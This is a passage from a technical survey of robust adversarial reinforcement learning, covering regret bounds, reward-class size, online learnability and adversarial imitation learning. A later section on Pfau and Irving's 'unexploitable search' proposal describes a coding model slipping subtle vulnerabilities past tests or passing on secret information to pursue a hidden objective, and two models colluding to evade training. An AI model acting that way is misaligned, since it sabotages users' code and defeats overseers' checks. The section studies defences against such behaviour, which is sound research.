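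Even with full feedback, rewards must be linear in the features. A designer can ensure this by adding each candidate reward as a feature, but this raises $d$. With 10 features for the transitions and 1,000 candidates, the factor $d^{3/2}$ in Cassel and Rosenberg's bound grows about a thousandfold. The reward player's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the policy player's regret is the bottleneck here. Zhong and Zhang's $K^{3/4}$ bound allows nonlinear rewards.

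### A reward player that reacts

An oblivious adversary fixes all the rewards before training starts, while an adaptive adversary can choose each one after seeing what the agent has done so far. The reward player in robust training is adaptive because it picks rewards under which recent policies did badly. A regret bound proved only for oblivious adversaries therefore doesn't apply to this player.

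If the agent knows its action values exactly, it makes no difference whether the rewards are fixed in advance or chosen adaptively, because Hedge's bound holds for every sequence of payoffs. It matters once the agent estimates something from random samples. Suppose the agent estimates 1,000 transition probabilities, all truly 1/2, from 100 samples each. An estimate picked in advance is typically off by about 0.05, but the largest overestimate is about 0.16. The agent's policies reveal something about its estimates, so an adaptive reward player may be able to choose rewards that make the worst errors matter most. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) handles this by proving error bounds that hold for all the reward sequences the reward player might choose.

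The algorithm by He also protects individual users' data and has regret of order $K^{3/4}$. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) allows adaptive rewards in the discounted setting. The table shows which of these results cover an adaptive reward player.

| Result | States and feedback | Regret | Covers adaptive rewards |
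|---|---|---|---|
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Table, full | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| Sherman and colleagues, 2024 | Linear, full | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| Cassel and Rosenberg | Linear, full | $\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| Moulin and colleagues | Linear and discounted, full | $\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| He | Linear, full | $K^{3/4}$ | Yes |
| Liu, Wei and Zimmert | Linear, bandit | $K^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt K$ inefficiently | No |
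| Liu, Wei and Zhou | Linear, bandit | $\sqrt K$ | No |

The newest and strongest bandit result is unsuitable because it solves a harder feedback problem than the designer has and assumes an adversary that does not react. Cassel and Rosenberg's result fits robust training best when episodes have a fixed length.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) that ordinary regret is the wrong measure against an adaptive opponent. It compares the agent with a fixed policy under the rewards that actually occurred, although the opponent would have reacted differently to that policy. Their alternative, policy regret, accounts for that reaction. They prove that policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes if the opponent has unlimited memory, because the opponent can base its behavior forever on the agent's first policy.

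This result doesn't undermine robust training, because the central inequality uses ordinary regret on the rewards that actually occurred. Policy regret is also low if both players have low ordinary regret. If the agent had repeated one policy throughout, a no-regret reward player would have held its average payoff to little more than the game value $v$, and the agent's actual average payoff is at least $v$ minus its average regret.

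*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies another game with linear features, in which one program controls both players. The total duality gap over training grows with the square root of the number of steps, but the opponent acts at every step instead of choosing one reward for the episode. Modeling uncertainty about one fixed reward in this way would be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent always passes through two rooms, $r_1$ is 1 only in the first, and $r_2$ is 1 only in the second. Either reward, fixed for the episode, gives a return of 1. An opponent that can switch between them uses $r_2$ in the first room and $r_1$ in the second, so the agent gets 0.

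### Discounted returns and imitation

The algorithm of Moulin and colleagues fits the discounted game used for the robustness guarantee. After each step, the process continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise restarts, so an episode lasts $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. Each episode works as follows:

1. The reward player chooses $r_k$, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far.
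2. The agent follows $\pi_k$ and adds the observed transitions to its regression data.
3. It computes new action values from the estimated transitions $\hat P$, the bonus $b$ and the current value estimate $V_k$:

$$Q_{k+1}=(1-p)\big(r_k+b+\gamma\hat P V_k\big)+p\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

4. It multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q_{k+1}}$ and rescales, as in Hedge.

In the formula, the agent moves with probability $p(s,a)$ to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ forever, and $p(s,a)$ is close to 1 where the agent is very uncertain. This encourages exploration and keeps the estimates bounded without clipping. Whenever the data have grown enough, the algorithm updates the bonuses and resets the policy to equal probabilities. A list of $d$ numbers and a $d\times d$ matrix are enough to describe each policy.

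The algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3K}+\sqrt{dH^{9/2}K\ln A}$, up to logarithmic factors. It was the first efficient algorithm for discounted linear processes whose regret grows at the optimal rate. It returns one policy drawn at random from those produced in training, which is enough when the reward is fixed. For robustness to many rewards, the designer should again keep the whole mixture.

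Moulin and colleagues also apply the algorithm to imitation. As in Abbeel and Ng's setting, the true reward has unknown feature weights, here called $w^*$. The expert's data contain the features but not the actions. A driving video, for example, shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the pedals. In each episode, a second learner chooses reward weights $w_k$ by online gradient descent. Let $f_E$ and $f_k$ be the average discounted features of the expert and of the agent in episode $k$. Then

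$$\sum_k\langle f_E-f_k,w^*\rangle=\sum_k\langle f_E-f_k,w_k\rangle+\sum_k\langle f_k-f_E,w_k-w^*\rangle.$$

The left side is the agent's total shortfall under the true reward. The first sum on the right is the policy player's regret against the expert, and the second is the reward player's regret against always choosing $w^*$. This is the apprenticeship-learning game with unknown transitions, and it works only because the regret bound holds even when the rewards depend on what the agent does.

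To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return, the method needs on the order of $d^3H^{9/2}\ln A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ expert samples, where $W$ limits the size of the weights. The sample count is optimal up to logarithms, but the episode count may not be, because its lower bound is only of order $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the maximum return, the method needs about 32 million episodes and the lower bound is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some interaction is necessary even with unlimited expert data, because the data can show which state is good without showing which action leads there.

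### An error floor that more rounds cannot remove

Real features rarely describe a process exactly. Liu, Wei and Zimmert define a $\zeta$-misspecified linear process, in which the linear formulas for transitions and rewards can each be wrong by up to $\zeta$. They introduce these errors on purpose by rounding features to a grid. They use a finer grid for longer training runs, which makes the errors small enough to do no lasting harm. With fixed features or a network of fixed size, $\zeta$ does not shrink as training continues.

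Suppose the agent's estimated action values always stay within $\varepsilon_Q$ of the true ones. In each state, an estimate may understate the better action by $\varepsilon_Q$ and overstate a worse one by the same amount, so the comparison can be wrong by $2\varepsilon_Q$. For discounted returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weights in the performance difference lemma sum to 1, and the error in the guarantee is also at most $2\varepsilon_Q$. If the policy player runs Hedge in every state and the reward player runs Hedge over $N$ candidates, the central inequality becomes

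$$v-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar d,r\rangle\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+2\varepsilon_Q.$$

The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, 4 actions, 10 candidates, $\varepsilon_Q=0.05$ and a game value of 0.5.

| Rounds | Terms that shrink | Floor | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.297 | 0.1 | 0.103 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.1 | 0.370 |
| 10 million | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.397 |

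After 100,000 rounds, further training adds almost nothing. The action values here can be as high as 10, so an error of 0.5% of their range can lower the return by 10% of its range. For example, in a process with one state, if action A gives a reward of 0.6 and action B gives 0.5, their action values differ by 0.1. Errors of 0.05 can make the two look equal, and the agent may then choose B forever.

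The proof compares the agent only with the optimal robust policy $d^*$, so errors matter only in states that $d^*$ visits. The training data, however, come from the agent's own policies. If $d^*$ visits a state 100 times as often as the agent did, an error there counts 100 times as much in the guarantee as in the average training error. A value network with a low training loss can therefore still leave a large error term in the guarantee. Exploration bonuses solve this problem for linear features, but there is no general way to compute bonuses that reliably cover a neural network's errors.

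Other approximations add to the error floor. If the reward player's estimate of each candidate's return has a persistent error of up to $\varepsilon_J$, the guarantee falls by up to another $2\varepsilon_J$. If the policy network cannot represent the policies needed to reach $v$, the guarantee is relative to the best worst-case return its policies can reach. Finding those policies is also difficult, because the return is not concave in the network's weights.

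### General function classes

Liu, Wei and Zhou survey theoretical results that go beyond linear processes with known features. Low-rank processes keep the linear formula for transitions, but the agent has to learn the features. Bilinear classes are broader and require only that certain prediction errors can be written as inner products. They are called on-policy if the agent can measure these errors by following the policy in question, and off-policy if it has to take other actions. In a coverable process, a single distribution of data covers the states and actions that any policy would visit. The table gives the best rates for full feedback, including rates proved for bandit feedback, because an agent with full feedback can ignore the extra information.

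| Setting | Regret |
|---|---|
| Linear, known features | $K^{1/2}$ in polynomial time |
| Low-rank, linear rewards | $K^{1/2}$ |
| Low-rank, arbitrary rewards | $K^{2/3}$ |
| Bilinear, on-policy | $K^{3/4}$ |
| Bilinear, off-policy | $K^{5/6}$ |
| Bilinear, off-policy, Bellman complete, linear rewards | $K^{4/5}$ |
| Coverable, Bellman complete, linear rewards | $K^{3/4}$ |

None of the results beyond the first row combines a $\sqrt K$ rate with polynomial computation. The algorithm for low-rank processes with arbitrary rewards is "oracle-efficient", meaning it is fast if another program solves its fitting problems. Gradient descent on a neural network isn't guaranteed to solve these problems. There is also no general reason for a network's value functions to be Bellman complete, so these theorems don't give a regret bound for the deep reinforcement learning programs that designers use.

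The central inequality still holds for any method, including neural networks, if the regrets are low. But the designer can no longer fully check this by computing the duality gap. Half of the check requires the best possible return under the average reward $\bar r$. Training a new agent on $\bar r$ gives only a lower bound on that return, so the estimated gap may be too small.

If the list of candidate rewards is short, the designer can evaluate the mixed policy reliably by running it and scoring every episode under every candidate. For 10 candidates and returns between 0 and 1, 10,000 episodes are enough to estimate all ten returns to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, however the agent was trained. With function approximation, the designer can therefore still measure the worst-case return over the list, but cannot prove that no other policy would do much better.

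## How large the reward class can be

With ten candidate rewards, a designer can measure a policy's worst-case return directly. A longer list is less likely to leave out the true reward, but it can lower the guaranteed return, require more training time and data, and make the worst candidate harder to find.

### The class of all rewards

Suppose the class contains every reward with values between −1 and 1. The reward player can choose −1 everywhere, so every policy has the same worst-case return of −1.

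Worst-case improvement over a baseline $d_0$ does differ between policies. The reward player's best choice is −1 wherever the policy goes more often than the baseline and 1 wherever it goes less often, which gives

$$\min_{-1\le r\le 1}\langle d-d_0,r\rangle=-\sum_{s,a}|d(s,a)-d_0(s,a)|.$$

The sum is the $L_1$ distance between the two occupancy measures. It is zero only if they are identical, so the policy player can do no better than copy the baseline. Suppose an agent copies an expert in nine episodes out of ten and visits only places the expert never goes in the tenth. Its worst-case improvement is −0.2, however good the tenth episode is.

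Minimizing decision regret leads to random behavior. In a process with one state and four actions, the reward player can assign 1 to the action that the policy chooses least often and −1 to the other three. A policy that chooses all four equally often limits the regret to 1.5, and every other policy has more.

A designer usually knows something about the reward. Suppose the class contains every reward that differs from a proxy $r_0$ by at most $c$ in each state-action pair. The worst-case improvement is then

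$$\langle d-d_0,r_0\rangle-c\sum_{s,a}|d(s,a)-d_0(s,a)|,$$

so a policy is sure to improve on the baseline only if it gains more than $c$ in proxy reward per unit of distance. A policy with a gain of 0.2 at a distance of 0.5 passes this test if $c$ is below 0.4. If the proxy ranges from 0 to 1, no policy can gain more than half its distance from the baseline. At $c=0.5$, copying the baseline is therefore optimal again. The bound for proxies with a known correlation makes a similar trade, with a different measure of distance.

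### Rounds, data and computation

For a list of $N$ candidates, a reward player that uses Hedge needs a number of rounds proportional to $\ln N$. An infinite class calls for a cover, which is a finite set of rewards from the class such that every reward in the class is within $\kappa$ of one of them in every state-action pair. The covering number $N(\kappa)$ is the size of the smallest cover. Replacing a reward with its neighbor in the cover changes a policy's return by at most $\kappa$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward player runs Hedge on the cover, and the policy player plans exactly, the central inequality becomes

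$$v-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar d,r\rangle\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\kappa)}{2T}}+\kappa.$$

In a small process, a manageable number of rounds is enough even for the class of all rewards between 0 and 1. With 20 states and 4 actions, assigning one of ten evenly spaced values to each of the 80 state-action pairs covers the class to within 0.05. This cover has $10^{80}$ members, but the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of that size, which is only 184. About 37,000 rounds reduce the learning error to 0.05, for a total error of 0.1. For a reward model with 70 million parameters, each with ten possible values, reaching the same learning error would take 32 billion rounds.

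Computation is a separate problem, because no program can store $10^{80}$ weights. Here the reward player can avoid storing them by adjusting the 80 values separately. Other classes don't allow this. For example, if the candidates are a million programs that each score an episode differently, Hedge would run all of them in every round.

Data matter when the players estimate returns from sampled episodes. With $m$ episodes from a fixed policy, all $N$ estimates are within

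$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true returns with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 95% confidence, the 10,000 episodes that estimate ten returns to within 0.02 also estimate a million to within 0.03, so extra candidates are cheap in data too.

### Threshold rewards

Some infinite reward classes are easy to estimate from data but impossible to learn online. Suppose each episode ends at a position between 0 and 1, and the reward $r_\theta$ is 1 if the position is at least $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. This class has no finite cover with $\kappa$ below 1, because any two of its rewards differ by 1 at positions between their thresholds. Yet 10,000 episodes are enough to estimate the returns under all of them to within 0.014 with 95% confidence.

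This works because thresholds have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of only 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. Thresholds can't do this for two points, because none gives 1 to the lower point and 0 to the higher one. When the VC dimension is finite, a moderate number of independent samples gives accurate estimates for the whole class.

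An opponent doesn't supply independent samples. Suppose the agent picks a position $x$ and presses a "high" or "low" button, and the reward player picks a threshold $\theta$, with $x$ and $\theta$ both strictly between 0 and 1. The agent earns 1 if it presses "high" when $x\ge\theta$ or "low" when $x<\theta$, and 0 otherwise. In the first round, the policy player places the agent at $x=1/2$ and tosses a private coin to choose the button. The policy player then discards every threshold for which that button was correct, moves the agent to the middle of the remaining interval, and repeats the process.

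The reward player can't predict the coin, so the agent is right half the time. But any threshold in the final interval would have made the agent wrong in every round. The reward player's expected regret is therefore $T/2$, whatever algorithm it uses.

The Littlestone dimension measures this difficulty as the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on any deterministic learner by asking for one label at a time, while some function in the class still fits all the answers. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) states that it is at least the VC dimension and at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) shows by the same repeated halving that it is infinite for thresholds on an interval. A learner that could choose the order of the questions would make at most two mistakes on thresholds.

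The button game also violates the minimax equality. If the policy player commits first, it can guarantee only 1/2, by pressing each button half the time. But it can earn almost 1 if the reward player first commits to any distribution over thresholds, by picking a position close enough to 1 and pressing "high". The equality in the earlier sections relied on a finite number of states.

Every failure of this kind comes from thresholds. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) restates a theorem by Saharon Shelah that a class with Littlestone dimension $d$ contains at least about $\log d$ functions that act as thresholds on some set of points. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) proves that the minimax theorem holds for games with payoffs of 0 and 1 if the payoff table contains no arbitrarily large triangular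 blocks, with 1s on one side of the diagonal and 0s on the other. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021) gives a matching condition for games with other payoffs.

Rounding removes the problem in practice. A computer that stores positions as 64-bit numbers can distinguish at most $2^{64}$ thresholds, a number whose natural logarithm is about 44. About 8,900 rounds of Hedge would then bring the learning error down to 0.05.

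### A reward player that best-responds

If the process has finitely many states and actions, the designer can make the number of rounds needed independent of the size of the reward class by having the reward player best-respond. Then only the policy player's regret matters. If the policy player runs Hedge in every state with exact action values, its regret bound is the same for ten rewards as for infinitely many.

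This does not help in the button game, because the policy player has infinitely many positions to choose from. After any run, a position above every threshold the reward player used would have earned 1 in each round, so now the policy player has the large regret.

The best response also has to be accurate. Suppose a million candidates all have a true return of 0.5, each episode earns 0 or 1 under each candidate, and the estimation errors are independent. After 100 episodes, the lowest estimate is typically about 0.26. Another candidate with a true return of 0.35 would usually have a higher estimate than that, so the reward player would miss it. The larger the class, the more data the reward player needs to distinguish a harmful reward from one whose return was underestimated by chance.

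### The cost of finding the worst reward

Choosing the worst reward may require searching the whole class. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study how much an ideal optimizer would help avoid such a search. Their learner has $N$ options and can call a program that returns, in a single step, the best option against any mixture of the opponent's past choices. The learner can also look up individual payoffs.

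Even with the optimizer, no algorithm choosing among $N$ options can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in total time much less than $\sqrt N$. Without the optimizer, the time is of order $N$. One algorithm that uses the optimizer achieves average regret $\varepsilon$ in time of order $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. It keeps track of the options that have been best at some point, and adds a random sample of about $\sqrt N$ others in case too many different options become the best. Ordinary statistical learning with the same optimizer takes time of order $\log N$. With $N=10^{12}$, ignoring constants, that is about 30 steps, compared with about a million for no-regret learning.

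The same limit holds for zero-sum games in which each player has $N$ options and a program that computes best responses. To find the value of such a game to within 1/4, with a probability above 2/3, the players need time of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithms. The proof hides the solution at the top of a hill:

1. Place the $N$ options at the corners of a cube with $\log_2 N$ dimensions, and give each a height such that only one corner is higher than all its neighbors.
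2. Let the player with the higher option win, except that if both choose the top, the payoff is 1/4 when the top height is even and 3/4 when it is odd.
3. Answer each request for a best response with the highest corner among the opponent's options and their neighbors. This is a correct best response, but it reveals only one step uphill.

Knowing the value to within 1/4 would reveal whether the top height is even. Earlier results of David Aldous and Scott Aaronson imply that determining this parity takes about $\sqrt N$ steps for the hardest arrangements of heights.

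A one-state process can produce any payoff table, so the limit applies to robust training in general. It doesn't apply if the policy player's side is small or has useful structure. With 20 states and 4 actions, for example, running Hedge in every state takes only 80 weights, and with an optimizer for the reward player, the whole computation needs little compute. No comparable structure is known to make the search easy for two large neural networks.

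A similar limit applies to infinite classes. In *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) analyze the double oracle method, in which each player keeps a short list of options, solves the small game between the lists, and adds a best response to the other side's solution. Regan and Boutilier's search for the reward with the most regret works similarly. Assos and colleagues prove that a variant of the method finds an approximate equilibrium whenever the Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite. But for payoffs of 0 and 1, their bound on the number of iterations is $C^{d/\varepsilon^2}$ for some constant $C$. With $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is 500. They expect the method to often finish much sooner.

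Part of this exponential dependence is unavoidable. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, consider a learner that can access the class only through an optimizer, which it may call any finite number of times on any data. When some function in the class fits all the answers, a learner with full access to the class makes at most $d$ mistakes. A learner with only the optimizer makes on the order of $2^d$ in the worst case, or about a million for $d=20$. If the learner gets the list of points to label in advance, it can avoid the exponential dependence with a number of calls polynomial in the number of rounds. A reward player has no such list because the policies it will face do not exist yet.

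### Imitation with large reward classes

Recent theorems on adversarial imitation learning show how the size of a reward class affects how much data an agent needs. The agent has $m$ expert demonstrations and can practice for $K$ episodes, but never sees the true reward. Its imitation gap is the most it falls short of the expert under any reward in the class.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give an algorithm that learns the rewards and the environment separately. In each episode it does the following:

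1. It runs the current policy and records what happens.
2. It updates the reward with a no-regret algorithm, whose loss is the agent's return in the latest episode minus the average return of the demonstrations.
3. It keeps every model of the environment that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one does.
4. It chooses the policy and model that together promise the highest return under the current reward.

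The output is a mixture of all the policies. The theorem assumes that the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, that the classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the optimal policy, and that the program can solve the planning problem in step 4. Let $N_{\mathcal R}$ be the covering number of the reward class and $\sigma_E^2$ the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in it. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, the number of demonstrations needed is of order

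$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ln N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a variance of 0.1, this comes to about 410 demonstrations for 1,000 rewards and 830 for a million, ignoring constants and other logarithms. Episode length appears only inside those logarithms. The number of practice episodes also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and depends mainly on how hard the environment is to model.

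Li and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, or 40 in this example. This lower bound lacks the factor $\ln N_{\mathcal R}$, so it remains open whether a large reward class requires more demonstrations at high precision. Their lower bound on practice episodes contains a factor of $e^{-m}$, which is already about two billionths with $m = 20$ demonstrations, so the bound is weak unless the agent has only a few demonstrations.

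The alternative is behavioral cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions and needs no reward class. Li and colleagues compare their result with bounds that Dylan Foster and colleagues proved for cloning in 2024. The number of demonstrations cloning needs depends on the number of candidate policies $N_\Pi$ instead of $N_{\mathcal R}$. The adversarial method therefore needs fewer demonstrations if the rewards are simpler than the policies, and none if there is a single known reward. Cloning does better with a deterministic expert in a random environment, because it only has to match actions, while the adversarial method has to estimate how often the expert visits each state.

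In experiments with neural networks, Li and colleagues gave each method 64 demonstrations on three simulated robots. On a humanoid, where the expert scored 5,885, their method scored 5,816, compared with 2,014 for the best earlier adversarial method in the test and 343 for cloning. On the other two robots, their method and the best earlier one scored within 2% of each other. These scores use the true reward and are averages of only three runs. They show that the method imitates well, but they don't measure how its worst-case gap depends on the reward class.

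### Regularizing both players

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain faster rates by adding a penalty for each player. The policy pays $\tau$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. The reward player pays for large rewards, so that in episodes of $H$ steps it maximizes

$$J_r^\tau(\pi_E)-J_r^\tau(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r_h^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_\pi[r_h^2]\Big),$$

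and the policy player minimizes the same quantity. Here $J_r^\tau$ is the return minus the KL penalty, $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, and $\omega$ sets how much weight falls on the expert's visits.

The theorem covers any convex class of rewards between −1 and 1 with finite covering numbers. It also assumes Bellman completeness for every reward in the class, and limits the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of state-action pairs can keep surprising a learner that has seen all the earlier ones. For fixed penalties, the duality gap of the regularized game is then of order

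$$\frac1K+\frac1m,$$

up to logarithmic factors, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt K+1/\sqrt m$. For a gap of 0.01, this replaces 10,000 with 100 if we ignore constants, which can be large.

The reward penalty helps because it limits the damage from sampling noise. Suppose two rewards differ by $x$ on typical data. With $m$ demonstrations, noise can distort the comparison between them by about $x/\sqrt m$, but the penalty adds a cost of order $\alpha x^2$. The most that noise can gain after paying this cost is

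$$\max_x\Big(\frac{x}{\sqrt m}-\alpha x^2\Big)=\frac{1}{4\alpha m},$$

which shrinks as $1/m$. The KL penalty has a similar effect on the policy player, whose loss becomes proportional to the square of its errors in the action values.

The table compares the number of demonstrations each method needs, ignoring constants and lower-order terms. The total reward over an episode can be as large as $H$ in the last row, but is at most 1 in the other rows.

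| Method | Demonstrations | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | $\ln N_\Pi/\varepsilon$ | Gap in return |
| Cloning, randomizing expert | $\sigma_E^2\ln N_\Pi/\varepsilon^2$ | Gap in return |
| Li and colleagues | $\sigma_E^2\ln N_{\mathcal R}/\varepsilon^2$ | Worst gap over the reward class |
| Zhou and colleagues | $H\ln N_{\mathcal R}/(\alpha\omega\varepsilon)$ | Regularized gap |

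Zhou and colleagues stress that their rate applies only to the regularized gap. A designer who cares about the ordinary gap has to choose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$ so that the penalties are too small to distort the result. Both parameters appear in the denominators of the bounds, so the requirement returns to order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Nor does the reward penalty prevent the collapse under unrestricted rewards. Without a KL penalty, a reward player that can choose any reward at each step turns the objective into

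$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{(d_E-d_\pi)^2}{\omega d_E+(1-\omega)d_\pi},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the probabilities that the expert and the agent are at a state-action pair at that step. This is zero only if the agent copies the expert. The penalty replaces the $L_1$ distance with a smoother one that is easier to learn from, but only a smaller reward class lets the agent do better than the expert.

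### Hidden objectives and unexploitable search

An adversary's rewards can also represent objectives that the agent itself might have. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025), a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns tasks where many outputs earn a high reward. For example, a coding model could choose a program that passes the tests but has a subtle vulnerability, and its visible reward would be just as high. Over many tasks, the model could use this freedom to pursue a hidden objective or pass on secret information.

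Pfau and Irving propose a game between two models, Alice and Bob, who correspond to the policy player and the reward player:

1. Bob sees the task and picks a classifier that labels outputs as "evil" or not. Alice doesn't see it.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the classifier does not label the output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar visible reward that the classifier accepts.

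The last rule stops Bob from labeling everything evil. Alice doesn't know which outputs Bob has ruled out, so she has to spread her choices.

Suppose $n$ outputs earn the full visible reward and all others earn nothing. With unlimited computation, Bob's equilibrium strategy is to pick one of the $n$ at random and accept only that one. Alice chooses uniformly among the $n$ and wins with probability $1/n$. If she chose some output less often, Bob would accept only that output. For $n=2$, this is the game with policies A and B. If 10% of the high-reward outputs satisfy a hidden objective, a uniform policy satisfies it 10% of the time, and on five independent tasks in a row with probability 1 in 100,000.

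Pfau and Irving start with the modest goal that at least half of Alice's outputs should be good. They rely on a symmetric-solutions assumption, which says that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. For example, someone might be able to remove a vulnerability without changing the rest of the program. But to guarantee one half, each bad output must also have its own good counterpart. If a clean program has ten variants with one vulnerability each, all ten are close to the same good program, and a uniform choice among the eleven is bad 91% of the time.

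### Shrinking the class to short prompts

The uniform equilibrium is also the optimum of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and a model can't reach it by trying every possible program. Pfau and Irving hope to do better by restricting Bob to classifiers defined by short prompts. A classifier labels an output evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with Bob's prompt than without it. The prompt "code without security flaws", for example, would rule out many vulnerable programs. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice wouldn't have to randomize over such details.

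Pfau and Irving expect an exponential speedup if prompts can describe every safety-relevant property in a length that grows only with the logarithm of the output's length. The speedup would follow from Hedge's bound, under which the number of rounds needed to reach a given error is proportional to the logarithm of the number of classifiers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), there are $50{,}000^{1000}$ possible outputs of 1,000 tokens, a number whose logarithm is about 10,800. The logarithm of the number of ten-token prompts is about 108. Reaching a learning error of 0.05 would therefore take about 2.2 million rounds with one classifier per output, but only about 22,000 with one per prompt.

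There would still be about $10^{47}$ prompts, far too many for Hedge to store. Even if each side had a perfect optimizer, Hazan and Koren's bound for unstructured games of this size is on the order of $10^{23}$ steps. Prompts with similar meanings define similar classifiers, which may make the search much easier, but no theorem guarantees this. Pfau and Irving warn that if Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal, they might collude to keep training from discovering better outputs.

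### Negated classifiers

A commenter on the proposal objected that the game could make a harmless model worse. If Bob can ask for code without flaws, he can also ask for code with flaws, and that classifier labels clean programs evil. Suppose these two classifiers are the only ones available. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob asks for clean code | Bob asks for flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| Clean program | 1 | 0 |
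| Flawed program | 0 | 1 |

If Alice always writes clean programs, Bob asks for flawed code and wins every time. At equilibrium, Alice writes flawed programs half the time, even if she would otherwise never write one. The commenter saw no way to reduce that rate from one half to near zero.

One of the two researchers replied that Bob prefers narrower classifiers because they accept fewer outputs. This is true when such classifiers are available to him. Suppose 99 clean programs and one flawed program earn the full reward. If Bob can single out any one of the 100, Alice chooses uniformly and writes the flawed program 1% of the time. If he can only separate clean from flawed, she writes the flawed program 50% of the time. But short prompts are meant to remove the classifiers that single out individual programs, which makes the game tractable but also strengthens the objection.

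The reply also distinguished three aims. The weakest is to stop Alice from always giving the same kind of answer. A stronger one is to stop her from pursuing the same hidden objective across many tasks. The game might achieve this even if most outputs had some flaw, as long as the flaws served different ends. The strongest is to make all harmful outputs rare. That would require most of Bob's classifiers to exclude every kind of harm, and the researcher doubted that this holds for prompts and backdoors in code.

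The commenter preferred a KL penalty relative to human behavior. People would take over from the AI at various points in a task and continue as well and as safely as they could. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and the penalty would keep the AI's behavior close to that model's. If people introduce a flaw in one program out of 1,000, an AI that always introduces it has a KL divergence from human behavior of at least $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. For a flaw that people introduce in one program out of ten, the minimum is 2.3. The penalty is therefore strongest against behavior that is rare in humans and weak against sabotage that resembles common mistakes.

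Unlike the game with two classifiers, this method gives a model that already behaves like a careful person no incentive to write flawed code. According to the reply, its drawbacks are that it needs a continuing supply of human work and holds models back once they surpass the people they imitate. The proposal is meant for AI systems that do AI research, where people who are capable enough may not be available.

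The same researcher said that a convincing test would start with a model that has learned from examples to write vulnerable code, and then train it on the game. The rate of vulnerabilities should return to normal after a number of steps proportional to the number of examples. In August 2025, AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* listed several related experiments among the questions on which AISI knew of no earlier work. They include a benchmark to detect when models exploit their freedom to choose among solutions, and a comparison of KL penalties, maximum-entropy training and games that reward diversity.

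## What goes wrong when both players are neural networks

Pfau and Irving's game pits one language model against another, and most practical adversarial training also uses a neural network on each side. The central inequality would still guarantee robustness for such players if their regret were low. But the regret bounds in the earlier sections hold for algorithms that adjust probabilities or occupancy measures, and gradient descent on a network's weights has no comparable bound.

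### Why network weights break the regret bound

The return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so moving a suboptimal policy's occupancy measure a small step straight towards the best one raises the return. Training a neural network changes its weights rather than changing the occupancy measure directly, and as a function of the weights, the return can have flat regions and separate peaks.

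In the game where A earns 1 only under $r_1$ and B earns 1 only under $r_2$, suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$ and chooses A with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Under $r_1$, the gradient of the return is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\sigma(\theta)=\sigma(\theta)\big(1-\sigma(\theta)\big),$$

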